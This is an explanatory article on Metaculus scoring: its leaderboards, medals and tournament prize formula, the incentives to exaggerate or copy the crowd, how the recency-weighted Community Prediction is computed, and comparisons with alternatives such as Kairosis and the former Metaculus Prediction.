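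Tournaments that ended before March 2024 keep their Relative scores and Takes, as do some that were under way at the time. When it introduced the new scores, Metaculus moved points and Relative scores to a "Legacy scores" section on each question's page. In August 2026, the Metaculus FAQ still linked to the old rankings by points.

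## Rankings, medals and prizes, and what they reward

A score on one question is weak evidence of skill, so Metaculus combines scores from many questions to rank people. Ranking by total score encourages people to answer as many questions as they can, while ranking by average score encourages them to skip questions where they expect to do only moderately well.

### The four leaderboards

The Baseline Accuracy leaderboard ranks forecasters by the sum of their Baseline scores over a set period. Someone who averages +10 on 500 questions gets 5,000 points and ranks above someone who averages +40 on 50 questions and gets 2,000.

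The Peer Accuracy leaderboard uses an average. The rule in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* amounts to

Peer Accuracy = (sum of Peer scores) / (sum of coverages, or 30 if that is larger).

A question adds 1 to the sum of coverages if the forecaster had a forecast standing the whole time, and 0.5 if they joined halfway through. The minimum of 30 limits the effect of luck. For example, someone who scores +100 on each of five questions gets 500/30, or about 17, and ranks below someone who scores +20 on each of 60 questions.

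Metaculus first ranked forecasters by their plain average score with no minimum number of questions, which put lucky people who had answered very few at the top. It then required 30 questions, but everyone at the top of the list had answered between 30 and 40. Next, it added scores of zero for anyone with fewer than 40 questions and took a plain average, which penalised people for joining questions late. For example, a forecaster who has scored +20 on each of 40 questions might join another halfway through and do equally well from then on. Their time-averaged score on the new question would be only +10, which would lower their plain average to 19.8. Since 2024, Metaculus has divided the total score by total coverage instead, which would keep this forecaster's average at 20.

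Forecasters still have a reason to be selective. Someone well above the minimum of 30 who averages +20 will lower their average by answering a question on which they expect +5, even if their forecast would improve the Community Prediction. Sempere and Lawsen proved a similar result for the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who averages 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Peer scores reduce this problem because they compare forecasters on the same question, but forecasters still benefit from choosing questions where they know more than others. For forecasters below the minimum, any positive score helps.

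The other two leaderboards rank commenters and question writers by h-index, which academics use to combine the number of a researcher's papers with how often others cite them. A commenter has an h-index of 10 if ten of their comments have at least ten upvotes each. For question writers, Metaculus counts the people who forecast on each question during the year and divides by ten, so ten questions with 100 forecasters each also give an h-index of 10. A question counts again every year that people forecast on it, so the author of a popular AI question that stays open for decades can keep getting credit for it.

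### Medals, ranks and paid work

The top 1% on a leaderboard win gold medals, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. Tournaments award medals in the same proportions. For the two accuracy leaderboards, Metaculus calculates these percentages from everyone who made at least one public forecast in the period, so medallists may outrank many people who barely took part.

Forecasters keep their medals, but their profile ranks depend mostly on recent ones. Metaculus gives 10 points for a gold medal, 4 for a silver and 1 for a bronze, and halves the points each year. A gold medal from three years ago is worth 1.25 points, slightly more than a new bronze.

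Comment and question-writing medals cover one calendar year, but accuracy medals can cover one, two, five, ten or more years. Metaculus assigns each question to the shortest period that contains both its opening and its scheduled close, and normally keeps it there even if it resolves early. This prevents optimists from getting credit too soon. Suppose ten five-year questions each have a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolve No at the end. Someone who forecasts 99% on all of them will probably have a very good score next week, when about five have resolved Yes, and a very bad one five years later, when the rest have resolved No.

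Metaculus also uses the leaderboards to help choose its paid Pro Forecasters. It combines results from the Peer Accuracy, Baseline Accuracy and Comments leaderboards over several periods. Peer Accuracy has the most weight, but candidates need good results on all three. They must also have at least 75 resolved questions, forecasts in several subject areas and a year of experience. Metaculus looks for people who explain their reasoning clearly and are willing to disagree politely with their peers. It may also recruit people who have proved themselves elsewhere.

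### Dividing a tournament's prize money

Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the weighted sum of their Peer scores, counting any skipped question as zero. Most questions have a weight of 1, but Metaculus may reduce the weight of closely related questions. For example, if an entrant scored +60 on each of four questions about the same AI model, a weight of 0.25 on each would reduce the questions' combined contribution from 240 points to 60.

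Each entrant with a positive total S then receives

prize = pool × S² / (sum of the squares of all positive totals).

Suppose three people enter a tournament with ten questions and a $1,000 pool. Dana averages +30, Eli +10 and Fay −40.

| Entrant | Total Peer score | Squared | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | +300 | 90,000 | $900 |
| Eli | +100 | 10,000 | $100 |
| Fay | −400 | does not count | $0 |

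Dana's total is three times Eli's, so Dana's prize is nine times as large. If Dana had finished with +340 and Eli with +60, Eli's share would have been $30. Tournaments that end after 1 June 2025 don't pay prizes below $50, so Dana would have received the whole pool.

Sylvain tested several prize rules on past tournaments. Prizes proportional to the total score gave everyone a very small share. The exponential rule that Metaculus was using gave the winner an average of 41% of the pool and the top ten together 61%. Squaring the total gave the winner 21% and the top ten 73%. Squaring also makes starting early more important, since someone who joins halfway through gets about half the total and so only a quarter of the prize. Under the exponential rule, a typical good forecaster who joined halfway through would have kept about 39% of the prize.

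### When exaggerating pays

Metaculus calls the tournament rule "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. It isn't exactly proper, because maximising the expected total score doesn't necessarily maximise the expected square of that total. For a forecaster with a total of 100, gaining 50 points adds 12,500 to the square, while losing 50 removes only 7,500. Taking a risk can therefore raise the expected prize even if it slightly lowers the expected score.

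Suppose an entrant has one question left and puts the probability at 60%, while everyone else says 50%. An honest forecast scores +18 if the event happens and −22 if it doesn't. A forecast of 99.9% scores +69 or −621. The table gives the expected square of the final total, counting negative totals as zero. This is roughly proportional to the expected prize if the other entrants hold most of the pool.

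| Total before the last question | Honest forecast of 60% | Forecast of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2,900 |
| +100 | 10,800 | 17,200 |
| +300 | 91,600 | 81,800 |
| +1,000 | 1,004,000 | 743,000 |

An entrant with a low total has little to lose and does best by exaggerating as much as possible. The best forecast is about 65% for an entrant with +300 and about 61% for one with +1,000, so a successful forecaster in a long tournament has almost no reason to exaggerate. Anyone who expects to finish just below the $50 minimum has another reason to gamble.

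Contests that reward only the winner have a much bigger problem, because forecasters can improve their chances of winning by exaggerating. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and another who believes it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. If the first instead enters more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which raises their chance of winning to 80% by their own estimate.

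Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a small tournament under the Metaculus scoring of 2021. A perfect forecaster, who knew the true probability distribution for each of five numeric questions, competed against 30 others. With honest forecasts, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three only 13.5% of the time. Distorting the forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In tournaments with about ten or more questions, distorting one forecast helped much less. The prize rule has since changed, but medals still depend on rank, so someone who cares more about a gold medal than about money may have a similar reason to exaggerate.

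The Peer score is proper, so it isn't the source of the problem. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a rule of the same form in 2004. Witkowski and colleagues adapted it to contests with a single prize by using the scores to set each entrant's chance of winning a lottery. Honesty is then always the best strategy, but even the best forecaster can have at most twice an equal chance of winning, or 2% in a contest with 100 entrants.

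Like the proportional prizes that Sylvain rejected, the lottery gives excellent forecasters too little. A second version holds a lottery for each event and awards the prize to whoever wins the most of them. With enough independent events, the best forecaster almost always wins. Witkowski and colleagues also proved that if a contest picks a single winner without using chance, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy.

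### Copying the Community Prediction

Since the Community Prediction is more accurate than most forecasters, people can rank highly by copying it. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, estimated in 2021 that someone who copied it on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters did worse per question than the Community Prediction. They weren't worried about newcomers who start from the Community Prediction and adjust it slightly, because small adjustments can improve the forecast and give people practice.

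Copying could also win money in tournaments. Metaculus calculated that a bot copying the median would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. If its owner had shared the bot with ten friends, their bots would almost certainly have taken most of the money without contributing any new information.

Metaculus addressed this with a hidden period, which lasts two or three days by default but weeks in some tournaments. Under the old prize rule, Metaculus could also give the hidden period extra weight when calculating coverage. At a weight of 50%, someone who waited for the reveal could have at most 50% coverage, which halved their prize, and at 100% they won nothing.

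A cleverer bot could enter 50% on every yes-or-no question during the hidden period and copy the median afterwards. Metaculus tested this on data from two tournaments and estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's life would put such a bot in the bottom half. Hiding it throughout would work even better, but Metaculus also wants to give its partners and the public up-to-date forecasts.

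Coverage no longer affects tournament prizes, so the hidden period's weight in coverage doesn't either. Sylvain illustrated the new rule with an invented tournament of 30 questions in which a "good" forecaster scores +10 on each, for a total of +300. The Community Prediction's average Peer score is about +13. Someone who copied it and scored 90% of that on each question would total about +350 and beat the good forecaster. Copying should therefore still earn prize money when the hidden period is short.

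When a user raised concerns about copying on the Baseline leaderboard, Metaculus said it would act if copying became a problem. It was considering a leaderboard based only on each person's last forecast before the reveal, and accuracy measures that exclude forecasts very close to the Community Prediction.

Sempere and Lawsen pointed out that people could also cheat by using fake accounts to enter bad forecasts, which would make their own look better by comparison. This would work well against the Peer score, because one terrible forecast greatly lowers an average of logarithms. Suppose 20 other people give the correct answer 50%, and someone adds five fake accounts that give it 1%. The cheat's Peer score rises by 78 points, but the 20 honest forecasters gain almost as much, so the cheat mainly gains on rivals who skipped the question.

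Tournaments can also discourage people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that the top ten forecasters on Metaculus typically commented on fewer than one in ten of the questions they answered. One of the ten said they had cut back because sharing hurt their results. Metaculus now awards part of the $5,000 prize pool to the best comments in each Metaculus Cup, a four-month tournament about current events. A well-reasoned comment can win even if its forecast turns out to be wrong.

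### Scores on a question that closes in 2200

Question 3479, on weakly general AI, opened on 18 January 2020 and is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. Metaculus always averages scores from a question's opening to its scheduled close, counting any time after an early resolution as zero. The rule has no exception for long questions or questions about dates, so it applies to this one.

Suppose a forecaster joined on the first day, kept a steady Peer score of +50 and saw the question resolve in January 2028. They would have been forecasting for 8 of the 180 years, so their final score would be

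50 × 8/180 = +2.2.

A steady score of +50 is exceptional, nearly four times the Community Prediction's average. A forecaster who achieved it after joining in October 2026 would finish with less than half a point, while the same score held throughout a three-month question would earn the full 50 points.

The score would hardly help them win a medal either. The question's scheduled life doesn't fit within any of the one-, two-, five- or ten-year medal periods, so it can't count towards those medals even if it resolves in 2028. The spot score, which ignores how long a forecast stands, doesn't help most people because Metaculus set the scoring time at 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, and anyone who joined later has no spot score.

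Forecasters may also not care about results they won't live to see. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on another platform who expected many points if a question resolved Yes soon, and said they wouldn't care about their forecasts by the time it could resolve No. Something similar could happen on question 3479. A forecaster might care only about their score if the question resolves before 2080, but give a 10% chance to a later date. Moving that 10% to earlier dates would improve their expected score in the cases they care about. The median they entered would then be a date by which they actually thought the question had only a 45% chance of resolving. But so few points are at stake that few people are likely to do this.

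The same low stakes give people little reason to forecast carefully for the score, yet 1,674 people had forecast on the question by August 2025. Most must have had other reasons, such as interest in AI or a wish to contribute to a forecast that journalists quote. Comments bring a quicker reward, because upvotes count towards a medal in the same year and a good record of comments can help someone become a Pro Forecaster. People who have already researched AI for shorter questions can also update their forecast on this one with little extra work. These reasons may encourage careful forecasts, but the number of forecasters doesn't show how much thought they put in.

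Shorter questions give forecasters a stronger incentive. If Metaculus asked every January whether weakly general AI would arrive that year, a forecaster who kept a score of +50 all year would earn 50 points and get feedback within about twelve months. If the event happened at the end of March, they would still earn about 12 points. But each question would cover only one year, so people who want to know whether general AI is more likely in 2030 or 2045 would still need longer questions.

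An early spot score can reward a careful forecast in full, however long the question stays open. Metaculus decided a $2,500 contest about the events of 2024 using a single snapshot of forecasts taken on 21 January that year. Entrants did not need to follow the news afterwards, but they also had no incentive in the contest to update their forecasts. On a question that lasts for decades, forecasters would still have to wait for it to resolve before receiving a score.

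The ranking that Metaculus suggested in 2023, based on forecasts 10% of the way through a question's life, would come too late for question 3479. The 10% point is in January 2038, while the community's median forecast is for 2027. Regular snapshots, perhaps once a year, would suit such a question better. Metaculus could weight them equally and fix the dates in advance, to give forecasters a reason to return each year.

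## Calculating the Community Prediction

The Metaculus forecast that newspapers quote is the Community Prediction, which weights forecasters only by how recently they forecast. Metaculus wants the figure to respond to big changes in opinion without letting a few outliers move it far.

### The steps on a yes-or-no question

Metaculus first keeps only each forecaster's latest standing prediction, so someone who has updated fifty times still counts once. It numbers these predictions from 1, the oldest, to N, the newest, and gives the nth a weight in proportion to

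w(n) = e^(√n).

Metaculus then orders the predictions from lowest probability to highest and adds up their weights until they reach half of the total. The prediction at that point is the weighted median, which becomes the Community Prediction.

Suppose five people have forecast whether an AI will win a certain contest this year.

| Forecaster | Order | Forecast | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
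| Gil | 1 (oldest) | 30% | 2.72 | 9.3% |
| Hana | 2 | 45% | 4.11 | 14.1% |
| Ivo | 3 | 40% | 5.65 | 19.3% |
| Jun | 4 | 70% | 7.39 | 25.3% |
| Kim | 5 (newest) | 60% | 9.36 | 32.0% |

Gil, who gave the lowest forecast, has 9.3% of the weight. Adding Ivo's weight, the next in order, brings the total to 28.6%, and adding Hana's brings it to 42.7%. Adding Kim's brings it above half, so the Community Prediction is Kim's forecast of 60%. With equal weights, it would be Hana's forecast of 45%.

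The difference is usually smaller on real questions. In an example from MetaculR, a software package for analysing Metaculus data, the weighted median for question 8997 was 72% and the unweighted median was 78%.

Metaculus' hypothetical question with forecasters Alex, Bailey and Cedar seems to ignore the weights. After Bailey withdraws, Alex's 80% and Cedar's 20% give a Community Prediction of 50%, the ordinary median. The formula gives Cedar's newer forecast 60% of the weight, so the weighted median would be 20%. Metaculus probably simplified the example, and the discrepancy hardly matters once a question has more than a few forecasters.

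The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody has visited a question for a year, the newest forecast still has the most weight.

Bots don't count towards the Community Prediction by default. When someone recalculates it with bots, the page labels the result "Include Bots". According to christian's *Updates to Metaculus API*, people can also download a version with equal weights to compare with the usual one, which is labeled "recency_weighted" in the data.

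### What the weights do in a large crowd

With five forecasters, the newest forecast has about three and a half times the weight of the oldest. With 100, the ratio is about 8,000 to one. The table shows how the weight is distributed in crowds of different sizes.

| Forecasters | Newest forecasters who hold about half the weight | Share held by the newest √N | Share held by the oldest half |
|---|---|---|---|
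| 36 | 7 | 47% | 12% |
| 100 | 12 | 43% | 3.7% |
| 1,700 | 55 | 40% | 0.0004% |

Question 3479, on weakly general AI, had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025. If all of their forecasts were still active, about 55 people held half the weight and about 180 held 90%. The median on a popular question therefore depends mostly on far fewer people than the total number of forecasters.

Metaculus says that about √N forecasters need to predict or update to change the Community Prediction substantially. This follows from the formula, because going back √N places from the newest forecast reduces √n by about ½ (√(N − √N) is close to √N − ½). The forecast at that place has e^(−½), or about 61%, of the newest forecast's weight. In a very large crowd, the newest √N forecasts together have about 39% of the total weight.

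That is enough to move a median a long way. Suppose 10 of 100 forecasters react to some news by raising their forecasts above everyone else's. They now hold 43% of the weight, so the highest forecasts among the other 90 people need to add only 7% to reach half. If those people's opinions don't depend on when they forecast, the Community Prediction rises from the middle of their forecasts to about the 88th percentile. With equal weights, it would rise only to about the 56th.

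If three more people join the ten, the group holds more than half the weight and the Community Prediction becomes one of their forecasts. With an unweighted median, this would take 51 people. The weighting lets the Community Prediction follow news quickly even if most forecasters never return, but the prediction can also move when no one has changed their mind. For example, if a newspaper article about AI attracts 60 new forecasters to question 3479, and they expect general AI sooner than the regulars do, the median will move earlier.

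One person can't move the Community Prediction much alone, because each forecaster has only one standing forecast. The newest forecast has 5.4% of the weight among 100 people and 1.2% among 1,700, which is still about 21 times an equal share. Someone who updates every day can keep most of that weight. In the larger crowd, a forecaster who doesn't return loses half of their weight once about 57 others have forecast or updated.

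### Combining curves and multiple-choice forecasts

On a numeric or date question, each forecaster submits a curve, which Metaculus normally records as 201 points on the cumulative curve. Metaculus uses the recency weights to combine these into one community curve. The headline number or date is the median of that curve. Metaculus doesn't give the arithmetic in the FAQ, but the usual method is to average the heights of the cumulative curves at each point:

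F(t) = [w(1) × F₁(t) + … + w(N) × F_N(t)] / [w(1) + … + w(N)].

Suppose only two people have forecast when an AI will pass some test. The older forecast, with 40% of the weight, gives a 20% chance before 2028 and a 30% chance before 2030. The newer one, with 60% of the weight, gives 60% and 80%. The community curve gives 44% and 60%, so its median lies between those dates, although the newer forecast's median is before 2028 and the older one's is after 2030. A community median can therefore fall in a period that no individual considers the most likely.

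If a question has an open bound, each forecaster must leave at least 0.1% of their probability beyond it. This probably explains why the community curve for question 3479 still had 0.1% of its probability before March 2020, even if no forecaster believed that a qualifying system had existed then.

For multiple-choice questions, medians taken separately for each option don't generally add up to 100%. Suppose three people with equal weight divide their probability among three companies as 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 30/20/50. The medians are 30%, 30% and 20%, which total 80%. Dividing each by 0.8 gives 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. The published figures for Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds do add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Metaculus must therefore either rescale the medians in this way or use a method such as averaging, which would give 36.7%, 36.7% and 26.7% in the example above.

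### Reaffirming, withdrawing and letting a forecast lapse

Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced the button for reaffirming a forecast, to help people find stale forecasts and renew those they still believed. Sorting by oldest prediction puts the forecasts most in need of attention at the top.

Reaffirming a forecast makes it the newest, which can move the Community Prediction. If Gil reaffirms 30% in the example above, his share of the weight rises from 9.3% to 32.0% and everyone else moves down one place. Gil and Ivo now have 46.1% between them, and adding Hana's share takes the total past half, so the Community Prediction falls from 60% to 45%, although none of the five people has changed their forecast.

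When forecasters reaffirm on a question group, they renew their forecasts on every subquestion they have answered. A forecaster who has thought carefully about this year's best score on an AI benchmark may therefore also renew an old guess about next year's. Forecasters can withdraw their forecasts on individual subquestions.

Metaculus keeps withdrawn forecasts in the graph of past Community Predictions, but a withdrawal can change the current one. In the example, the Community Prediction drops to 45% if Kim withdraws and stays at 60% if Gil does.

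By default, Metaculus lets a forecast stand for 10% of the question's life before withdrawing it automatically, but forecasters can change this period. Programmers who submit forecasts through the site's data interface can set an exact expiry time for each one. Forecasters can reaffirm a lapsed forecast, but they earn no score for the time it was withdrawn.

Removing old forecasts concentrates the weight among fewer people. If the number of standing forecasts falls from 100 to 36, about 7 people hold half the weight instead of about 12. The remaining forecasters check the site often or read its reminder emails, but they aren't necessarily the best forecasters.

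On question 3479, the default is 18 years, and Metaculus mentions no upper limit in the FAQ. A forecast from January 2020 could therefore stand until January 2038, more than ten years after the community's median date as of October 2026. The recency weights do more than the default to limit the influence of stale forecasts on this question, since the oldest half of such a large crowd has almost no influence. But they can't make up for a lack of new forecasts. If only 20 people forecast or update in a year, most of the 55 who hold half the weight will have forecasts more than a year old.

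Both rules favour people who update often. This is reasonable for a question about an election next month, where someone who hasn't looked for three weeks has probably missed something. It is more doubtful for questions about general AI. A person who has studied the subject for years may have good reason not to change their date whenever a company releases a model, but they lose weight to people who do. They can regain it by reaffirming their forecast, which takes one click, if they remember.

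### What a median ignores

*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the main argument for a median. It recommends excluding badly calibrated outliers if possible and using a geometric mean for the rest. Otherwise, it recommends a method that resists outliers, such as the median. An open website with thousands of members clearly can't exclude all its badly calibrated outliers.

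In the example with five forecasters, the median is less sensitive to an extreme forecast than the geometric mean of the odds, a common alternative. The geometric mean of the odds is calculated by averaging the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and converting the result back to a probability. With the recency weights, it gives 54%. If Gil had entered 0.1% instead of 30%, perhaps by mistyping, and his weight were the same, it would give 40%. The weighted median would still be 60%, because Gil's forecast would be below it in either case.

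The median limits the influence of extreme forecasts, which can make it less accurate when those forecasts contain real information. The geometric mean of the odds is more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the median. On 856 resolved questions, with recency weights, it had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the ordinary mean (lower scores are better).

In *Metaculus and medians*, a blogger makes the more basic objection that forecasters have no way to show how strongly they hold a view. The blogger quotes a friend who was sure that the cryptocurrency Tether would not collapse in 2021. In a market, the friend could have bet heavily against a collapse, but a forecast on Metaculus would count no more than one from someone who knew nothing about Tether.

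The objection is strongest on yes-or-no questions. An expert who has spent a month on a question and a visitor who has spent ten seconds on it may both enter 5%, and they will have about the same influence if they forecast at about the same time. Letting people choose their own weight would give the expert more influence, but it would do the same for anyone who was confident and wrong. In a market, such people lose money and have less to bet later. Metaculus would need some other penalty, or would have to weight people by their track records.

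If Metaculus averages forecasters' curves in the usual way, forecasters can show conviction on date questions through the shape of their curves. Suppose two people have equal weight. One is certain that an event will happen during 2028, while the other spreads their probability evenly over the twenty years from the start of 2026. The average cumulative probability is 5% at the start of 2028 and 57.5% at the end, so the community median falls in 2028. The second person's own median is at the start of 2036, but it has little effect because their curve is so flat.

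*Metaculus and medians* also criticises the use of a median as the headline forecast for quantities that could be extremely large. When 203 people forecast in 2022 how many monkeypox infections there would be that year, the Community Prediction was about 248,000, but the community curve gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. The blogger calculated a mean of about 1.7 million, seven times the median. Someone deciding how much vaccine to buy might care more about the mean, since a rare disaster would account for much of the harm.

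The mean is fragile, though, because a few carelessly drawn tails could determine it. The blogger ignored differences beyond the 95th percentile in that calculation, and including them up to the 99th raised the mean to 4.7 million. The blogger acknowledges that most people probably paid little attention to the ends of their curves, because the site displays the quartiles and the median.

The same problem could arise with forecasts of deaths caused by AI. The blogger imagines a community that gives a 40% chance that AI kills everyone and a 60% chance that it kills one person. The median is one death, while the mean is more than three billion. The blogger gives 9,200 as the misleading headline figure, but that is close to a geometric mean, not a median. No single number describes this belief well, so readers would need to see the whole curve.

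For the date of general AI, the median is a better choice than the mean, which is undefined if some of the probability belongs to "never". A reader who replied to the post suggested question 3479 as a case where a mean would be silly, and the blogger agreed that the median matters more for dates.

### Testing whether recent forecasts deserve more weight

Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions, this generally gave more accurate results than weighting all forecasts equally, but it may not always help. When nothing important has happened for months, an old forecast may be as good as a new one, and reducing its weight throws away information.

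Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, tried to solve this by estimating when opinion last changed. They assume that a change is more likely to have happened recently than long ago, with a 10% chance of one between any two consecutive forecasts. If R forecasts have arrived so far, the starting probability that the last change came at forecast r is

0.1 × 0.9^(R − r).

Next, the method divides the scale from 0 to 100% into five equal bins and counts the forecasts in each bin before and after every possible change date. A date becomes more likely if the forecasts after it cluster in a few bins and those before it have a different pattern. Combining this evidence with the starting probabilities gives the chance that opinion last changed at each date. The method then weights each forecast by the probability that it came after the last change and takes the weighted median.

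In an invented example with three possible dates for the change, the calculation gives them probabilities of 0.5%, 95.9% and 3.7%. Forecasts between the first and second dates get a weight of 0.005, those between the second and third get 0.963, and those after the third get 1. These weights jump where opinion seems to have shifted, while Metaculus' weights always rise smoothly from the oldest forecast to the newest.

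Hassoun and colleagues compared their method with three others on 650 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, which on average lasted 145 days and received 893 forecasts. They calculated each method's combined forecast early, midway and late in each question's life. The skill scores below measure improvement over an unweighted median, where 1 is perfect foresight and 0 is no improvement.

| Weighted median | Brier score (lower is better) | Skill score from Brier scores | Skill score from log scores |
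|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | +0.060 | +0.046 |
| Newest 20% of forecasts only | 0.143 | −0.135 | −0.011 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | −0.211 | −0.040 |

Kairosis was the only method to beat equal weights, though by a small margin. The large negative skill scores exaggerate the practical differences, which the Brier scores show better. Each skill score compares a method's error with the unweighted median's error on the same question, so when the median is almost perfect, even a small extra error produces a huge negative number.

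The test didn't include Metaculus' own formula. The exponential method favored recent forecasts much more strongly than that formula does, putting half its weight on about the last seven. With 893 forecasts, Metaculus' formula would put half the weight on about the newest 40. Keeping only the newest 20% gives equal weight to about 179 forecasts, so the newest 90 or so hold half the weight. Metaculus' formula therefore falls between two methods that failed to beat equal weights, which is some reason to doubt it.

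However, Hassoun and colleagues could not tell which forecasts came from the same person, so they used all of them. Someone who updated ten times could count ten times, and an unweighted median included forecasts that people had since abandoned. Metaculus removes those before it applies any weights. The results are evidence against discarding old opinions too quickly, but they don't show how the Community Prediction would have compared with an unweighted median of everyone's latest forecast.

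The evidence on numeric questions is weaker. Kairosis had a skill score of +0.042, with a standard deviation of 0.027, on more than 200 of them. Hassoun and colleagues combined single numbers rather than whole curves. These questions also lasted an average of 85 days, and date questions about AI last far longer.

Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, found that the community was less accurate on questions where its forecast moved more. A more likely explanation than the one raised by one reader, that updating makes forecasts worse, is that forecasts move most on questions that are hard to predict. If updating did make forecasts worse, favouring recent updates would be a mistake. Another reader suggested that the early forecasts on the questions with more movement were bad. The analysis reduced that problem by measuring movement only in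 the second half of each question's life, but it couldn't separate the effect of updating from the difficulty of the question.

Even a method that detects every change of opinion can't determine whether the new opinion is right. Hassoun and colleagues show several questions on which Kairosis quickly and accurately followed the crowd towards the wrong answer, perhaps because people had overreacted to news. The Community Prediction has the same weakness. If a new AI model impresses people more than it should, the forecasters who react first will have the most weight until others update or reaffirm their forecasts.

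## Weighting forecasters by their track record

Metaculus calculates the Community Prediction without considering how accurate its forecasters have been. Weighting them by track record could make the prediction more accurate and stop a burst of newcomers from moving it.

A forecast that weights people by their past scores may give the most weight to those who were merely lucky, because past scores are a noisy measure of skill. In practice, carefully estimated weights often do worse than equal ones, although in theory they should do better. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. For more than seven years, Metaculus calculated a forecast weighted by track record alongside the Community Prediction, so people could compare the two.

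### How the Metaculus Prediction worked

Metaculus launched this second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, in June 2017. The algorithm was proprietary, but Metaculus described its main steps. The algorithm calibrated each forecaster's predictions, gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. Metaculus hoped the result would be better than even the best individual forecaster.

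Calibrating a forecaster means correcting for their habitual errors. For example, if someone's 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, an algorithm can treat their next 90% forecast as 75%.

Metaculus weighted forecasters by an internal reputation score, which started at −0.5 for every new forecaster. When a question resolved, Metaculus compared the points each person had earned with everyone else's, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster's reputation was roughly the average of these results over time. This usually penalised people who joined a question late, because they had little time to earn points, and even an excellent late forecast could lower a forecaster's reputation.

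Pushing a forecast towards 0 or 1 is called extremising. It makes sense when people know different things. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen. Each now says 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%, but any ordinary average of the two forecasts is still 75%. Extremising corrects this by raising the odds to a power d greater than 1:

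new odds = (p / (1 − p))^d.

Here, d = 2 gives the correct 90%. If both people had read the same article, 75% would already be correct and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. Metaculus forecasters can usually see the Community Prediction and read each other's comments, so much of their information overlaps.

### The Brier score

Most comparisons of the two forecasts use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and what happened:

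Brier = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability of Yes and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Forecasters minimise their expected Brier score by setting their forecast p equal to the event's true probability q, so the score is proper. Their expected score is then q(1 − q), which depends only on the question. Even a perfect forecaster can expect no better than 0.21 on events that are 70% likely, so comparing forecasters is only fair if they answered the same questions.

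### How much more accurate was it?

On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. By the formula above, this tiny gap is the same as the gap between a forecaster who always knew the true chance and one who was always off by about three percentage points.

One supporter of the algorithm claimed a much bigger advantage, saying that from 2015 to 2021 it had outperformed the community median by 24% on yes-or-no questions and by 9% on continuous ones. A critic replied with figures from Metaculus' track record. The table gives average Brier scores on yes-or-no questions for the forecasts at resolution, the forecasts at closing, and an average over the whole time forecasts were open.

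| Questions | Forecast | At resolution | At closing | All times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Community Prediction | 0.121 | 0.123 | 0.153 |
| All | Metaculus Prediction | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.146 |
| From July 2018 | Community Prediction | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.147 |
| From July 2018 | Metaculus Prediction | 0.108 | 0.113 | 0.156 |

Over the full record, the Metaculus Prediction was only about 4% to 6% better. From July 2018, when the algorithm had been running for about a year, the prediction was worse at all three times.

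The supporter explained that the 24% came from a different set of figures, the "Metaculus postdiction". This applies the current algorithm to each old question and calibrates it with data from all the other questions, including those that resolved later. On 885 yes-or-no questions, the postdiction's average log score at resolution was 0.519, which is 24% higher than the community's 0.419. Higher scores are better.

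The postdiction might indicate how well the algorithm could perform with more data, but it isn't a fair test of the forecasts people saw. If someone forecast badly in 2017 and very well from 2018 to 2021, the postdiction can give their 2017 forecasts a lot of weight, which nobody would have known to do at the time.

The percentage is also misleading because it depends on where zero falls on the scale. On this log scale, a 50% forecast appears to score 0 and a perfect one 1. If so, the community typically gave about 67% probability to the actual outcome, and the postdiction gave about 72%. The same improvement reduces the gap to a perfect score from 0.581 to 0.481, or by 17%.

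The critic accepted that the algorithm had done better on continuous questions. From July 2018, its average log score at resolution was 2.35, compared with 2.28 for the community, and it also scored higher at the other two times. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive come from continuous questions, so the algorithm may have been more useful for them. But none of those questions had resolved, and skill on questions that resolve within a few months may not carry over to questions that last for decades.

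### Why the time of evaluation matters

A forecast can be very accurate when a question resolves, because almost all the news is available by then, even if it was badly wrong for most of the time the question was open. On questions that had resolved by mid-March 2023, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.092 at resolution but 0.126 over all times.

The choice of when to score forecasts can also reverse which of two looks better. Suppose a question lasts ten months and the event happens. One forecast stays at 30% for nine months and then jumps to 99%, while another stays at 60% for nine months and then rises to 95%. At resolution, the first forecast scores better, with a Brier score of 0.0001 against 0.0025. Averaged over the ten months, it scores worse, with 0.44 against 0.14.

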